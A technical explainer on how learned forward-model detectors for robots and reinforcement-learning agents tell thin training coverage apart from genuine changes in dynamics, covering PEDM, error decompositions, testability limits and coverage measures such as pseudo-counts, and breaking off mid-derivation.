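# Telling thin training coverage from a real change in dynamics when a learned forward model raises an alarm

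## What a forward-model detector measures

A forward-model detector monitors a machine that acts in the world, such as a robot, or a simulated agent. It uses a forward model, which is a program fitted to recorded experience that predicts the machine's state after its next action. At every step, the detector compares the prediction with what happened and raises an alarm if the error passes a threshold. Engineers want such monitors because a controller trained under one set of conditions can behave unpredictably under another, often without any outward sign until something breaks. The alarm is hard to interpret because a large error can mean that the machine or its surroundings have changed, or that the machine has entered states the model's training data barely covered.

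Suppose a robot arm that sorts parts on a bench is reaching towards a bin at the far edge. The forward model predicts that the elbow will turn eight degrees, but it turns only five, so the monitor raises an alarm and the arm stops. The operator has two possible explanations. The elbow motor may be failing, in which case the arm should stay off until someone repairs it. Or the motor may be fine and the prediction wrong, because the arm rarely took this posture while engineers were collecting data. In that case, a few more recordings at the far bin would fix the problem, and taking the elbow apart would waste a day.

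Both situations occur with real robots. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with an arm whose base joint had an offset that no joint sensor registered. The arm missed its targets by about 36 mm until their software estimated the offset and corrected the commands. *ILeSiA* (2024) describes a camera-based risk monitor that is not a forward model but has a similar problem. Most of its remaining mistakes, including some false alarms, came on runs that strayed from the training data, and adding a few of those runs to the training set raised accuracy to nearly 100%. A common response to such alarms is to stop the machine and call a person. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) describe an operator who then works out how best to retrain the agent. Retraining makes sense for some causes, but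 it can't fix a burnt-out motor.

### Visitation and dynamics

Some terms from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards) make the two explanations exact. A state, s, is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its joint angles, its speeds and perhaps the position of an object. An action, a, is a command the agent issues. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The dynamics, written p(s′|s,a), are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state s′ from the current state and action. A transition is one step of experience, the triple (s, a, s′).

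The action here is the command sent to the motor, regardless of how the motor responds. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes a stuck actuator among its simulated faults, and the detector's log contains only the policy's commands, as ordinary logs would. A failing motor therefore counts as a change in the dynamics, even though the bench, the parts and gravity have not changed, because the same command from the same state now leads to a different state.

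The probability of meeting any particular transition splits into two factors:

$$p(s,a,s') = p(s,a)\; p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The factor p(s,a) is the visitation, or how often the agent is in state s and takes action a there. The other factor, p(s′|s,a), is the dynamics. A dynamics shift, such as the broken elbow, is a change since training in p(s′|s,a) for at least some state-action pairs. A visitation shift is a change in p(s,a) while p(s′|s,a) stays the same everywhere, as when the foreman moves the bin to the far edge and the arm starts reaching for it.

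The factors are easy to separate in theory but harder to separate in operation, because the outcome of each action is the starting point for the next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out that a deployed policy helps generate its own future inputs, whereas test inputs in image classification typically come from outside. A dynamics shift therefore usually changes the visitation too. For example, one fault in that benchmark multiplies every change of state by a constant, and the agent, acting on the altered states, soon enters regions it never met in training. A visitation shift, however, does not change the dynamics. Even if the arm reaches for the far bin all week, the motor's response to a given command in a given posture stays the same, apart from the effects of wear.

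Training coverage is the amount of training data at or near a given state-action pair, and a sparse region is a set of pairs with little or none. An agent can enter a sparse region without any shift. A pair that comes up once in 100,000 steps will most likely be missing from a training set of 9,000 steps, and when it comes up after deployment, the forward model has to extrapolate from other pairs.

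### PEDM, step by step

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which is a good example to examine. PEDM is still a standard point of comparison. When Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in 2026, only their own new methods scored higher.

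The procedure starts with a policy that already performs its task well. Haider and colleagues trained one for each simulated task until it stopped improving, then ran it unchanged for 50 episodes under normal conditions. Each step gave one transition. They fit the forward model on 45 of the episodes and held back the other five.

Next they trained five neural networks on these transitions. Each network began from different random weights and received its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement, so that the five would not all learn exactly the same function. For a given state and action, a network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of the next state. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate is

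$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const.}$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a prediction error but increases the logarithm term, so the best choice is a variance that matches the scatter of outcomes in the data. Each network can therefore represent noise, meaning randomness in the dynamics that more data would not remove (also called aleatoric uncertainty). Using five networks addresses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and which more data can reduce. The five may give different answers where the transitions in the data do not determine the answer.

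After deployment, PEDM runs at every step. The detector takes the current state and the chosen action and draws 200 samples from each network's predicted distribution, which makes 1,000 candidate next states. Once the real next state arrives, the detector computes the squared error of every candidate, averaged over the d coordinates of the state, and keeps the smallest:

$$h_t = \min_{b\le 5,\; k\le 200}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\hat{s}^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

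Here b indexes the networks and k indexes the samples. The detector raises an alarm if the score h exceeds a threshold set from the held-out episodes.

Because PEDM takes the minimum, one good guess out of 1,000 is enough for a transition to pass as normal. Suppose that on the sorting arm all candidates for the elbow lay between 7.4 and 8.6 degrees. The observed five degrees is then 2.4 away from the nearest, and the score is high. If one network had spread its samples from four to twelve degrees, some candidate would probably have landed close to five and the score would have been near zero. A miss therefore tends to score low if at least one network predicts a wide range, and high if all five predict narrow ranges far from the observed value. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum worked best. In theory, with enough samples, the minimum would approach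 zero for any transition, changed or not, but they did not see this at 200 samples per network.

Each test episode ran normally until a random moment, when a disturbance began and lasted to the end. The disturbance made body parts heavier, pushed on one part of the body, or changed the actions by scaling them, offsetting them or adding noise. Severe versions altered the original values by up to 100%, minor ones by about 1%. The tasks were Cartpole (a cart balances a pole), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), and Pusher and Reacher (robot arms). The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one; random scoring gives 0.5.

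| Detector and disturbance | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, severe | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Distance to nearest training data, severe | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| PEDM, minor | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

PEDM performs close to chance at detecting minor disturbances. Haider and colleagues accept this because the policies earned almost the same reward with or without the disturbance, and an operator can usually tolerate missing a harmless change. They concede that the line between minor and severe disturbances is not always clear.

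The middle row shows a simple baseline that has no forward model and ignores actions. It measures only how far the agent is from the nearest training data. On HalfCheetah it does about as well as PEDM, probably because a severe disturbance throws the runner into states it never visited before, which are far from that data. We therefore can't determine from the AUROC of 0.93 alone how much of PEDM's error came from the altered physics and how much from the unfamiliar states that resulted. Cartpole separates the two effects better. The policy there is robust enough to keep the pole in familiar states despite the disturbance, so the baseline's AUROC falls to 0.49, while PEDM still reaches 0.96. This shows that a forward model can detect a dynamics shift in well-covered territory, where checking the states alone finds nothing.

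### Where the coverage comes from

All 45 training episodes come from the policy that the detector will later monitor. Cartpole has 200 steps per episode, which gives 9,000 transitions. Pusher has 150, which gives 6,750, too few to cover a space of 20 state coordinates and seven action coordinates. A trained policy does nearly the same thing every time, so its transitions fall within a narrow band, and the networks have no training data outside it.

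The practice is common. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), an early benchmark for this problem, used far more data, with 10,000 trajectories for each environment, but these also came from one trained policy per environment. This works well as long as the same policy keeps running from the same kinds of starting position, because the data are densest where the agent spends its time. Using one policy also means that coverage depends on the state and action together. If the arm has held a posture thousands of times but always moved left from it, its first move to the right is in a sparse region, even though the posture is familiar.

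### Two meanings of an alarm

Whether an alarm in a sparse region is a mistake depends on what the alarm is supposed to mean. In the literature on out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data), an alarm can mean either that the situation is unfamiliar or that the transition probabilities have changed.

Papers often start from situations the agent has not seen but formally define only changes to the dynamics or observations. In their abstract, Haider and colleagues call for an alert when an agent meets situations it has never seen before, but their formal definition covers only environment changes that shift the transition function. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), which aims to clarify the terminology, also begins with situations the agent did not encounter in training. It then defines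 sensory anomalies, which corrupt the observations but leave the dynamics unchanged, and semantic anomalies, which change p(s′|s,a). An agent with working sensors that enters an unfamiliar part of an unchanged environment fits neither definition. Zollicoffer and colleagues use "novelty", which suggests unfamiliarity, to mean a permanent change in the observations or the transition dynamics.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, face the problem more squarely. Their headline definition is the changed-dynamics one: a transition is out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs from the distribution met in training. Written out, the condition is

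$$\mathbb{P}\big(T_t(s_2\mid s_1,\Pi(s_1)) \neq T_d(s_2\mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))\big) > \delta$$

where Π is the learned policy, T_d the transition function in deployment and δ a tolerance. Everything hangs on T_t. If it stood for the true dynamics of the training environment, only a dynamics shift could satisfy the inequality. But Prashant and colleagues define it as the empirical transition function, the one that the learner actually experienced, and an empirical function can be wrong simply because the learner saw too little. They intend this. They speak of "environment-based" cases, where the transition function has changed, and "state-based" cases, where the agent reaches a state that it met too seldom in training or one where outcomes are highly random, and they want a single detector to catch all of them.

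Their scoring shows what the choice of meaning does to the same alarm. In the Pendulum task, a trained policy rarely produces high velocities, so Prashant and colleagues count high-velocity states as out of distribution. Let the detector fire in such a state, in an environment that nobody has altered. For their state-based AUROC, which they compute on unaltered environments, the alarm can count as a correct detection. For their environment-based AUROC, detections on unaltered environments supply the false positives. They leave PEDM's state-based result blank, on the grounds that it would be unfair to grade a detector on a job it was not built for. (On the environment-based measure PEDM gets 0.691 for CartPole, well below the 0.96 of the original paper. The policies and disturbances differ, and some of the altered values lie close to the normal ones, so the two figures are hard to compare.)

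A detector that responds to thin data can do very badly when the goal is to detect changed dynamics. In the Cartpole and Pusher tests of Haider and colleagues, each episode opens with a short start-up phase in which the machine moves from its initial position to a stable one. Little of the training data comes from this phase, so detectors that track data density give it high anomaly scores, even though its dynamics are normal and the test labels it as normal. As a result, the nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of only 0.27 on Cartpole under minor disturbances, far worse than guessing. Many of those high scores would have been right if the goal were to detect unfamiliar states. PEDM's error is only slightly higher during start-up, which is encouraging but not a hard test. All 45 training episodes passed through that phase, so the model had a fair amount of data there, though less than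 elsewhere.

A forward-model detector is also an unreliable measure of unfamiliarity because, as Mittag and colleagues point out, an agent can enter unfamiliar territory where every transition remains perfectly predictable. If the sorting arm stretches into a new posture and the elbow behaves there as it does elsewhere, the forward model may extrapolate correctly. The error then stays small and the detector raises no alarm, however little data the region has.

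Someone who wants the arm to slow down whenever it leaves the movements it has practised has good reason to treat an alarm as a sign of unfamiliarity, but would do better to measure training coverage directly. An operator who repairs the arm needs an alarm to indicate a change in dynamics, so for her any alarm while the motor is healthy is false, however odd the posture was.

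## Why thin data and changed dynamics produce the same error

The operator cannot tell from the size of a prediction error whether the motor is healthy. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested a monitor on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ball, carry it to a target and hold it there. They trained the arm with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a forward model and a policy from the same experience. Engineers usually discard the forward model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept theirs running. At every step it predicted the next 16 steps, and the monitor later averaged the absolute differences between those predictions and what happened.

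The smoothed error peaked at around 1.5 in the first 100 steps, while the arm found, gripped and lifted the ball. It fell to about 0.4 once the ball reached the target. At step 480, Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate an actuator defect, so that the same command turned the elbow further. The error then rose to about 1.0, which was still below its earlier peak.

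The normal grasp therefore produced a larger error than the fault. An alarm threshold of 0.8 would have caught the fault but would also have stopped a healthy arm mid-task. A threshold above 1.5 would have missed the fault. Domberg and Schildbach do not attribute the earlier peak to thin coverage or any other cause, and the error curve alone can't show what caused it.

### What the monitor measures

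A short derivation shows why. Write x for a state-action pair (s, a), and take one coordinate of the next state, such as the elbow's angle. Under the training dynamics the outcome is f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the average outcome and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ²(x). The forward model predicts f̂(x). By the time the arm is at work, the average outcome may have moved by some amount d(x), which is zero if the dynamics are unchanged. The prediction error is then

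$$y-\hat f(x) = \big[f(x)-\hat f(x)+d(x)\big]+\varepsilon$$

Squaring this gives the square of the bracket, the square of ε, and twice their product. The bracket is a fixed number once training has ended, and ε averages to zero, so the product also averages to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|y-\hat f(x)|^2\,\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big|f(x)-\hat f(x)+d(x)\big|^2$$

The same formula holds for several coordinates at once if σ² is the sum of their noise variances. It contains the noise, the model error f(x) − f̂(x), and the change d(x), but the monitor measures only their sum. Keeping the sign of the error doesn't help separate the model error from the change, because both enter with the same sign.

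The formula does not give PEDM's score exactly, because PEDM uses the nearest of 1,000 candidates instead of a single prediction. But those candidates are drawn from fitted means and variances, so the observed outcome can still be far from all of them, either because the means were wrong or because a change in dynamics has moved the outcome. A change in dynamics can also affect the noise but not the average. For example, a worn bearing that makes the elbow jitter would raise σ² and leave d at zero.

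Because the model error and the change add up before squaring, they can also cancel. Suppose the model predicts that the sorting arm's elbow will turn eight degrees at the far bin, but a healthy elbow would turn eleven, so the model error is three degrees. If the motor weakens and the elbow turns three degrees less, the prediction is exactly right and the monitor raises no alarm.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, especially for a machine with twenty state coordinates, but partial cancellation is more common. In one coordinate, a shift lowers the expected error whenever it points the opposite way to the model error and is less than twice the size of that error. If the two directions are unrelated, about half of all shifts point the opposite way. Partial cancellation is mainly a problem in sparse regions, because where the model error is small, it can hide only small shifts.

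### How the model error depends on coverage

The simplest forward model is a table that stores the average outcome for each state-action pair. If the agent visited a pair n times in training, the stored average varies around the true one with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single outcome. If σ² is 0.01, this variance is 0.000025 after 400 visits and 0.01 after one. Even after one visit, the expected squared error of the next prediction is 0.02, only twice what it would be with unlimited data. Sampling variance alone therefore can't explain a very large error at a pair that the agent visited even once in training.

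Most forward models also have to predict at pairs the agent never visited. In linear regression, the model is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the variance of its prediction at x is

$$\sigma^2\,h(x),\qquad h(x)=x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x$$

where each row of the matrix X is one training input. Statisticians call h(x) the leverage. It is small near the centre of the data and grows with distance in directions where the data vary little. For example, take 100 recordings of a single input with mean zero and standard deviation one. The leverage (including a constant term in the model) is then 1/100 + x²/100. Ten standard deviations from the centre it is still only 1.01, so the expected squared error again roughly doubles.

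Collecting all the data from one trained policy can make the leverage far higher. If the policy's action is an exact linear function of the state, XᵀX has no inverse. The data then cannot separate the state's effect on the outcome from the action's, so the prediction for any other action is essentially arbitrary.

These formulas cover only the variance of the fit. They assume that the truth has the same form as the model, and when it doesn't, predictions outside the data can be far off. No formula based on variance captures this error, which is called extrapolation bias. Suppose the true average outcome is x², and an engineer fits a straight line to data spread evenly between 0 and 1. With plenty of data, the best line is x − 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range. At x = 2, the line predicts 1.83, but the truth is 4. A million more recordings between 0 and 1 would shrink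 the variance to almost nothing but leave this error of 2.17 unchanged.

Neural networks have the same problem in less predictable forms. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that outside the range of the training data, the predictions of a network built from ReLU units quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. ReLU units pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. The proof does not automatically extend to the smoother units that many current networks use. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a network using one of these, GELU, diverged on both sides of the data, although the shape of a single unit suggests that the network should flatten out on one side.

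*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant instead as inputs move away from the training data. The constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For the sorting arm, that would be something like the elbow's average movement over all training steps, which could be badly wrong at the far bin. Neither behaviour has much to do with the elbow's real dynamics, and it's hard to know in advance which one a given forward model will follow.

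Training several networks and comparing their predictions may not expose the bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, split a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance, where bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many possible training sets and training runs. They argue that common estimates of epistemic uncertainty measure part of the variance and leave out the bias. In one example, they trained an ensemble on a synthetic curve whose left side has almost no noise but is hard to learn. The networks were systematically wrong there but disagreed little, and their error raised the noise estimate instead.

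*Can we trust our models?* (2026) gives a partial reply. It accepts that the spread of a well-calibrated model's predictions cannot encode bias, but argues that one can still trust such a model locally where its calibration holds, meaning that its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors around the input in question. This is reasonable for regions with data, but checking the calibration in a sparse region requires outcomes from that region, which are missing.

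### Errors that remain with plenty of data

Some transitions are hard to predict however often the agent has made them. Contacts are the usual example in robotics. When a gripper closes on a ball, a millimetre can decide whether the ball settles or slips away. If the sensors don't register that millimetre, its effect is noise to the forward model, and σ² is large. Even if they do register it, the outcome jumps at the moment of contact, and a network that fits smooth functions tends to smooth over the jump, so the model error stays large as well.

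*Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021) found that networks trained on 5,000 trajectories with hard contact still predicted worse than networks trained on only 100 with soft contact. A reference predictor built on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, also had single-step errors nearly 20 times larger for hard contact than for soft. Those errors accounted for only about half of the learned models' training error on hard contact. The other half probably came from the networks' difficulty in fitting functions that change so abruptly.

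Contact may explain the early peak in Domberg and Schildbach's experiment. They trained the agent until its performance converged, so it had presumably picked up the ball many times, and thin coverage seems a less likely cause than the difficulty of predicting a grasp. The arm was also moving much more than it did later, when it only had to hold the ball still. But this is a guess from the task description, and testing it would require counting how often similar grasps occurred in the training data.

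An operator therefore can't conclude that the motor has failed just because the error is large in a well-covered region. She also needs to know how large the error normally is there. A detector can partly allow for this by dividing the error by the expected variance.

### Two pairs with the same error

Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 at two state-action pairs, A and B. The agent visited pair A 400 times in training, and the dynamics there have since shifted by 0.5. It rarely visited pair B, so the model's prediction there is off by 0.5 even though the dynamics haven't changed. The table also includes pair B after a shift that happens to offset the model error, and a familiar contact with a lot of noise.

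| Case | Training visits | Noise variance | Model error | Change | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 400 | 0.01 | about 0 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Pair B | few | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Pair B after an offsetting shift | few | 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| Noisy contact | 400 | 0.26 | about 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

If the noise has the same bell-shaped distribution at pairs A and B, their errors have the same distribution as well as the same average, apart from a negligible uncertainty in A's stored average. A threshold of 0.3 on the size of the error would raise an alarm about 98% of the time at either pair, but only about 0.3% of the time at a well-covered, unchanged pair with the same noise. The threshold therefore works very well on the data an engineer would use to set it, but it cannot separate A from B.

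The pairs differ in their training data. After 400 visits, the average outcome at A is known to within about 0.005, so if the model has fitted those visits properly, an error of 0.5 must come from something else. With noise of only 0.1 per step, a change is by far the best explanation. At B, the data is thin enough that the model could easily be wrong by 0.5, which makes the alarm uninformative. A failed motor could also produce an error of 0.5 there, so low coverage is no reason to declare the motor healthy. The operator can use coverage estimates to judge when an error is good evidence of a shift.

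Domberg and Schildbach instead treat the error as a measure of how familiar the situation is to the agent. They argue that DreamerV3 trains its forward model and its policy on the same data, and that the forward model, which compresses and then reconstructs observations, reconstructs them poorly when they are far from that data. They therefore assume that a noticeable error coincides with a situation the policy hasn't been trained well enough to act in.

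For an emergency stop this is a sensible assumption, since the policy may act badly at both pair A and pair B. It is less sensible for the noisy contact, which the policy may handle well. Domberg and Schildbach write that a prediction error does not reveal its source, relevance or practical significance, and that they could not distinguish some of the changes they made from noise.

They did find that a change to one part of the robot tended to produce errors concentrated in the state variables connected to that part, while a global change, such as stronger gravity, often produced small errors across many variables. After the elbow fault, the largest discrepancy was in the elbow's own rotational velocity. This pattern helps locate a problem but doesn't establish its cause, because a model with little data on an outstretched elbow would also make its worst predictions about the elbow.

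### Why no test can do better without data or assumptions

Where there are no training data, neither squared error nor a more sophisticated statistic can distinguish thin data from changed dynamics unless the designer assumes something about the dynamics.

Suppose the sorting arm never reached for the far bin in training, and its elbow motor fails before the first attempt. The elbow now turns five degrees, plus or minus some noise. A second arm is identical everywhere else, but its elbow has always turned five degrees in that posture. Neither arm visited the posture in training, so their training data have the same distribution. Both elbows turn five degrees when the arms reach for the bin, so their new data have the same distribution too. A test that receives only these data must therefore raise an alarm equally often on the two arms, even though any alarm on the second is false.

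If p stands for the original dynamics in the unvisited region and q for the dynamics after the failure, the argument is

$$P_{p\to q}(\text{alarm}) = P_{q\to q}(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha$$

where the arrow runs from training to deployment and α is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept in any unchanged environment. The power against the failure is therefore at most α. With α at 5%, the test catches the broken motor at most 5% of the time, which a test that ignored the data and raised alarms at random could match. A thousand further reaches would measure the five degrees very precisely, but they wouldn't show what the elbow did before it failed. (If the motor fails after a few reaches, the situation is better, because the early reaches supply the missing data.)

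Chen and Xia (2026) reach a closely related conclusion for supervised learning in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. When new inputs fall outside the region the old data occupied, any rule relating those inputs to labels is consistent with the old distribution. The usual measures of how much the rule has changed are then undefined and can't be estimated from samples.

Chen and Xia propose a replacement that remains well defined, which matches new inputs with old ones, mostly nearby, and compares the labels across each match. But this measures something slightly different. If the sorting arm's elbow responds differently in different postures, comparing a new posture with an old one gives a difference above zero even when the arm has no fault. A repair technician would still have to decide how much of the measured shift is normal variation between postures.

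*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves a stricter result that applies even where old and new data overlap. It studies tests of whether two groups follow the same rule from inputs to outcomes when their inputs cover the same region. If the inputs are continuous and a test keeps its false-alarm rate at α for all continuous distributions, its power is at most α against every possible change. The proof relies on *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018), which showed that a similar problem is untestable without restrictions.

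A continuous state almost never repeats exactly, so a rule that varies on a scale finer than the spacing of the data can imitate any change. The new points may land where the rule has always been different. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) calls this a "blind spot": for every case with a real effect, there is one without it that looks the same to the test. We have to assume that an elbow doesn't behave so erratically, though nobody expects it to. Even the 400 visits to pair A are normally visits to states near A, and they count as evidence only if nearby states respond similarly. The same paper constructs a valid test with real power for the case where the true average outcomes are already known, which here means that the model error is zero and the ambiguity with d disappears.

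Longer monitoring cannot replace reference data either. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) considers a monitor that compares a stream of new observations with a fixed sample recorded under normal conditions. If the false-alarm guarantee must hold for almost every such sample, and for every distribution it could have come from, the monitor's power is again no better than the false-alarm rate. Requiring the guarantee only on average over samples makes useful power possible, but the size of the fixed sample still limits that power, even if the monitor runs forever. Averaging does not help in the far-bin case, because no training sample from that arm would include the posture.

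### Assumptions that break the tie

Useful detectors rely on assumptions about what an unchanged machine could do. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) sorts the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three groups. One can assume that the whole function has a known form (such as a straight line), that it has a general property (such as smoothness or periodicity), or that it follows a mechanism (such as a physical law).

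The most common smoothness assumption is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the average outcome can change from one state-action pair to another. If the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the nearest training data is 0.1 away, the average outcomes at the two pairs can differ by up to 0.2 without any change in the dynamics. Suppose the average at the nearby pair is known precisely, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the new outcome is 0.5 away from that average. The difference exceeds the bound by 0.3, or three standard deviations, which is strong evidence of a dynamics shift. If the nearest data were 0.3 away, the bound would allow a difference of 0.6, and the same outcome would be unremarkable.

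The bound also determines which shifts go unnoticed. In the first case, the healthy average could be 0.2 above the neighbour's and the failed average 0.2 below it. A shift of 0.4 would then leave the outcome within the permitted range.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply the idea directly to the model error. Writing x̄ for a training pair, they show that

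$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \le L\,|x-\bar x| + |f(\bar x)-\hat f(\bar x)|$$

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the true dynamics and the model. If the model is good, L can be much smaller than the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. In their one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.19, every point in the chosen region is within 0.36 of the training data, and the largest training error is 0.12. The model error is then at most 0.19 anywhere in the region. They use the bound to keep a robot's plans where its model is reliable, but a detector could use it too, because without noise any larger error would have to come from a change in the dynamics.

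L is hard to find. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slopes between pairs of samples, which requires samples from the region of interest, and they note that L can be larger outside that region. Their method also assumes that the true dynamics have no noise, because two identical inputs with different outcomes would give an infinite slope. Hard contact causes a similar problem, since the outcome can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs.

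Pfister and Bühlmann avoid choosing a constant by assuming that the function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. The result depends on what "extreme" means, as the earlier example of x² shows. Between 0 and 1 the slope lies between 0 and 2. If it stays within those limits, the outcome at x = 2 must lie between 1 and 3, so the true value of 4 would raise an alarm even though the function hasn't changed. If the limit applies to the curvature instead, the method gives exactly 4, because the curvature of x² is the same everywhere. The data between 0 and 1 fit both assumptions equally well, so an engineer has to choose between them on other grounds.

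Physical knowledge can apply much further from the training data than a smoothness bound, because the same quantity affects the machine in many states. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. A net force of 2,000 newtons should accelerate it at between 1.90 and 2.11 metres per second squared. If it accelerates at only 1.5 on a road it has never driven on, we can tell without training data from that road that something other than the unknown mass is responsible. Weighing the car once would narrow the predicted range for every road.

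*ContactNets* (2020) builds this kind of structure into a learned model of contact and gets realistic dynamics from sparse data. But the model assumes that objects are rigid, that they don't bounce, and that the equations for motion without contact are exact. Even a rubber ball with no fault would violate the first two.

Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* why such violations are hard to resolve. An unknown parameter, such as the mass, affects the dynamics the same way at every instant, so more data will eventually determine it if the model has the right form. But nobody can tell from inside the model whether its form is right. If the sorting arm's gears have always slipped slightly at full stretch and the equations leave this out, the first reach to the far bin will look like a failing motor.

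In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) use shared parameters in a detector that monitors a robotic crane through cameras. They trained its models in simulation while randomly varying properties such as motor strength, which ranged from 50% to 150% of normal. One network estimates these properties from the crane's recent movements, and a forward model uses the estimate to predict the next state. The detector can raise an alarm when the prediction error is large or when the estimate has moved away from its normal value.

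The test of AWARE used 240 real crane runs, 80 of them normal, 40 with a collision and 120 with a weakened motor. With camera data alone, AWARE classified anomalies 26% better than the strongest alternative. When the weakened motor's strength was within the range used in training, AWARE identified the right motor in 88% of cases. Naming the motor is far more useful to a technician than reporting a bare error, because a weak motor should affect every movement that uses it, whereas a gap in the training data should affect only some of them. However, the test had no separate category for healthy runs in unfamiliar postures, so the 88% doesn't show how often thin coverage would be mistaken for a weak motor. Collisions also have no parameter in the model, so AWARE detects them mainly through the prediction error.

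## Measuring how well training covered a state-action pair

An engineer can use a smoothness bound only if she knows how far the arm's current posture and command are from the nearest training data. She could count nearby recordings, measure the distance to them, or check whether several models trained on them agree. These measures sometimes conflict, and none directly measures the forward model's error.

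### Leaving out the outcome

A coverage measure should depend only on the state and the action, so that the detector can compute it before the next state arrives. Some methods instead compare the whole transition (s, a, s′) with the training data. The density of a transition is p(s,a) p(s′|s,a), which is small if either factor is small. A low density could therefore mean an unfamiliar state-action pair or a familiar pair with an unfamiliar next state.

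Suppose the sorting arm made the same reach 400 times in training, and the elbow always turned about eight degrees. If the motor then weakens and the elbow turns only five, the density of the posture and command alone is as high as before, but the density of the full transition is low because no training transition looks like this one. An operator who took the low transition density as a sign of thin coverage would blame the training data when the cause was the weakened motor.

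One comparison by Haider and colleagues hints at the size of this effect. On Cartpole under severe disturbances, a version of their nearest-neighbour baseline that searched over (s, a, s′) reached an AUROC of 0.65, against 0.49 for the one that looked only at states. Extra sensitivity to changed dynamics is welcome in a detector, but it would spoil a measure of coverage. (The new version added the action as well as the next state, so the outcome may not account for all of the gain.)

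Using the model's predicted next state is safer, because the prediction depends only on s and a. *SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) searches the training data for transitions close to (s, a, ŝ′), where ŝ′ is the prediction. It uses the distance to them to decide which simulated transitions to trust in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) score only the predicted state. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same images as the forward model, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that the state is unfamiliar. When they penalised plans for this error, a simulated robot arm that moves cloth finished at an average distance of 5.4 from its goal over five scenes, down from 9.2. The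 score suits planning, but a monitor would need to use it more carefully, because the forward model may wrongly predict that an outstretched arm will return to a well-practised posture. The predicted state then looks familiar even though the state-action pair that led to it is not.

Even a coverage measure based only on (s, a) eventually changes after a fault, because a fault usually also changes which state-action pairs the system visits. Coverage at the first large error is therefore more informative than coverage 50 steps later.

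### Counts and distances

If states and actions come from a short list, the engineer can store the number of visits n(s,a) to each pair in a table. The count gives the sampling variance, σ²/n. The table becomes useless when there are many continuous coordinates. Splitting each of Pusher's 27 coordinates into just two bins gives 2²⁷, or about 134 million, cells for 6,750 training transitions, so more than 99.99% of the cells stay empty.

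Pseudo-counts replace the table with a model that assigns a probability to every pair (or, for continuous states, to a small cell around it). Let ρ be the probability of a pair before one extra training update on that pair, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, they would be N/n and (N+1)/(n+1), where N is the number of visits to the pair and n the number of all observations. Solving for N gives

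$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

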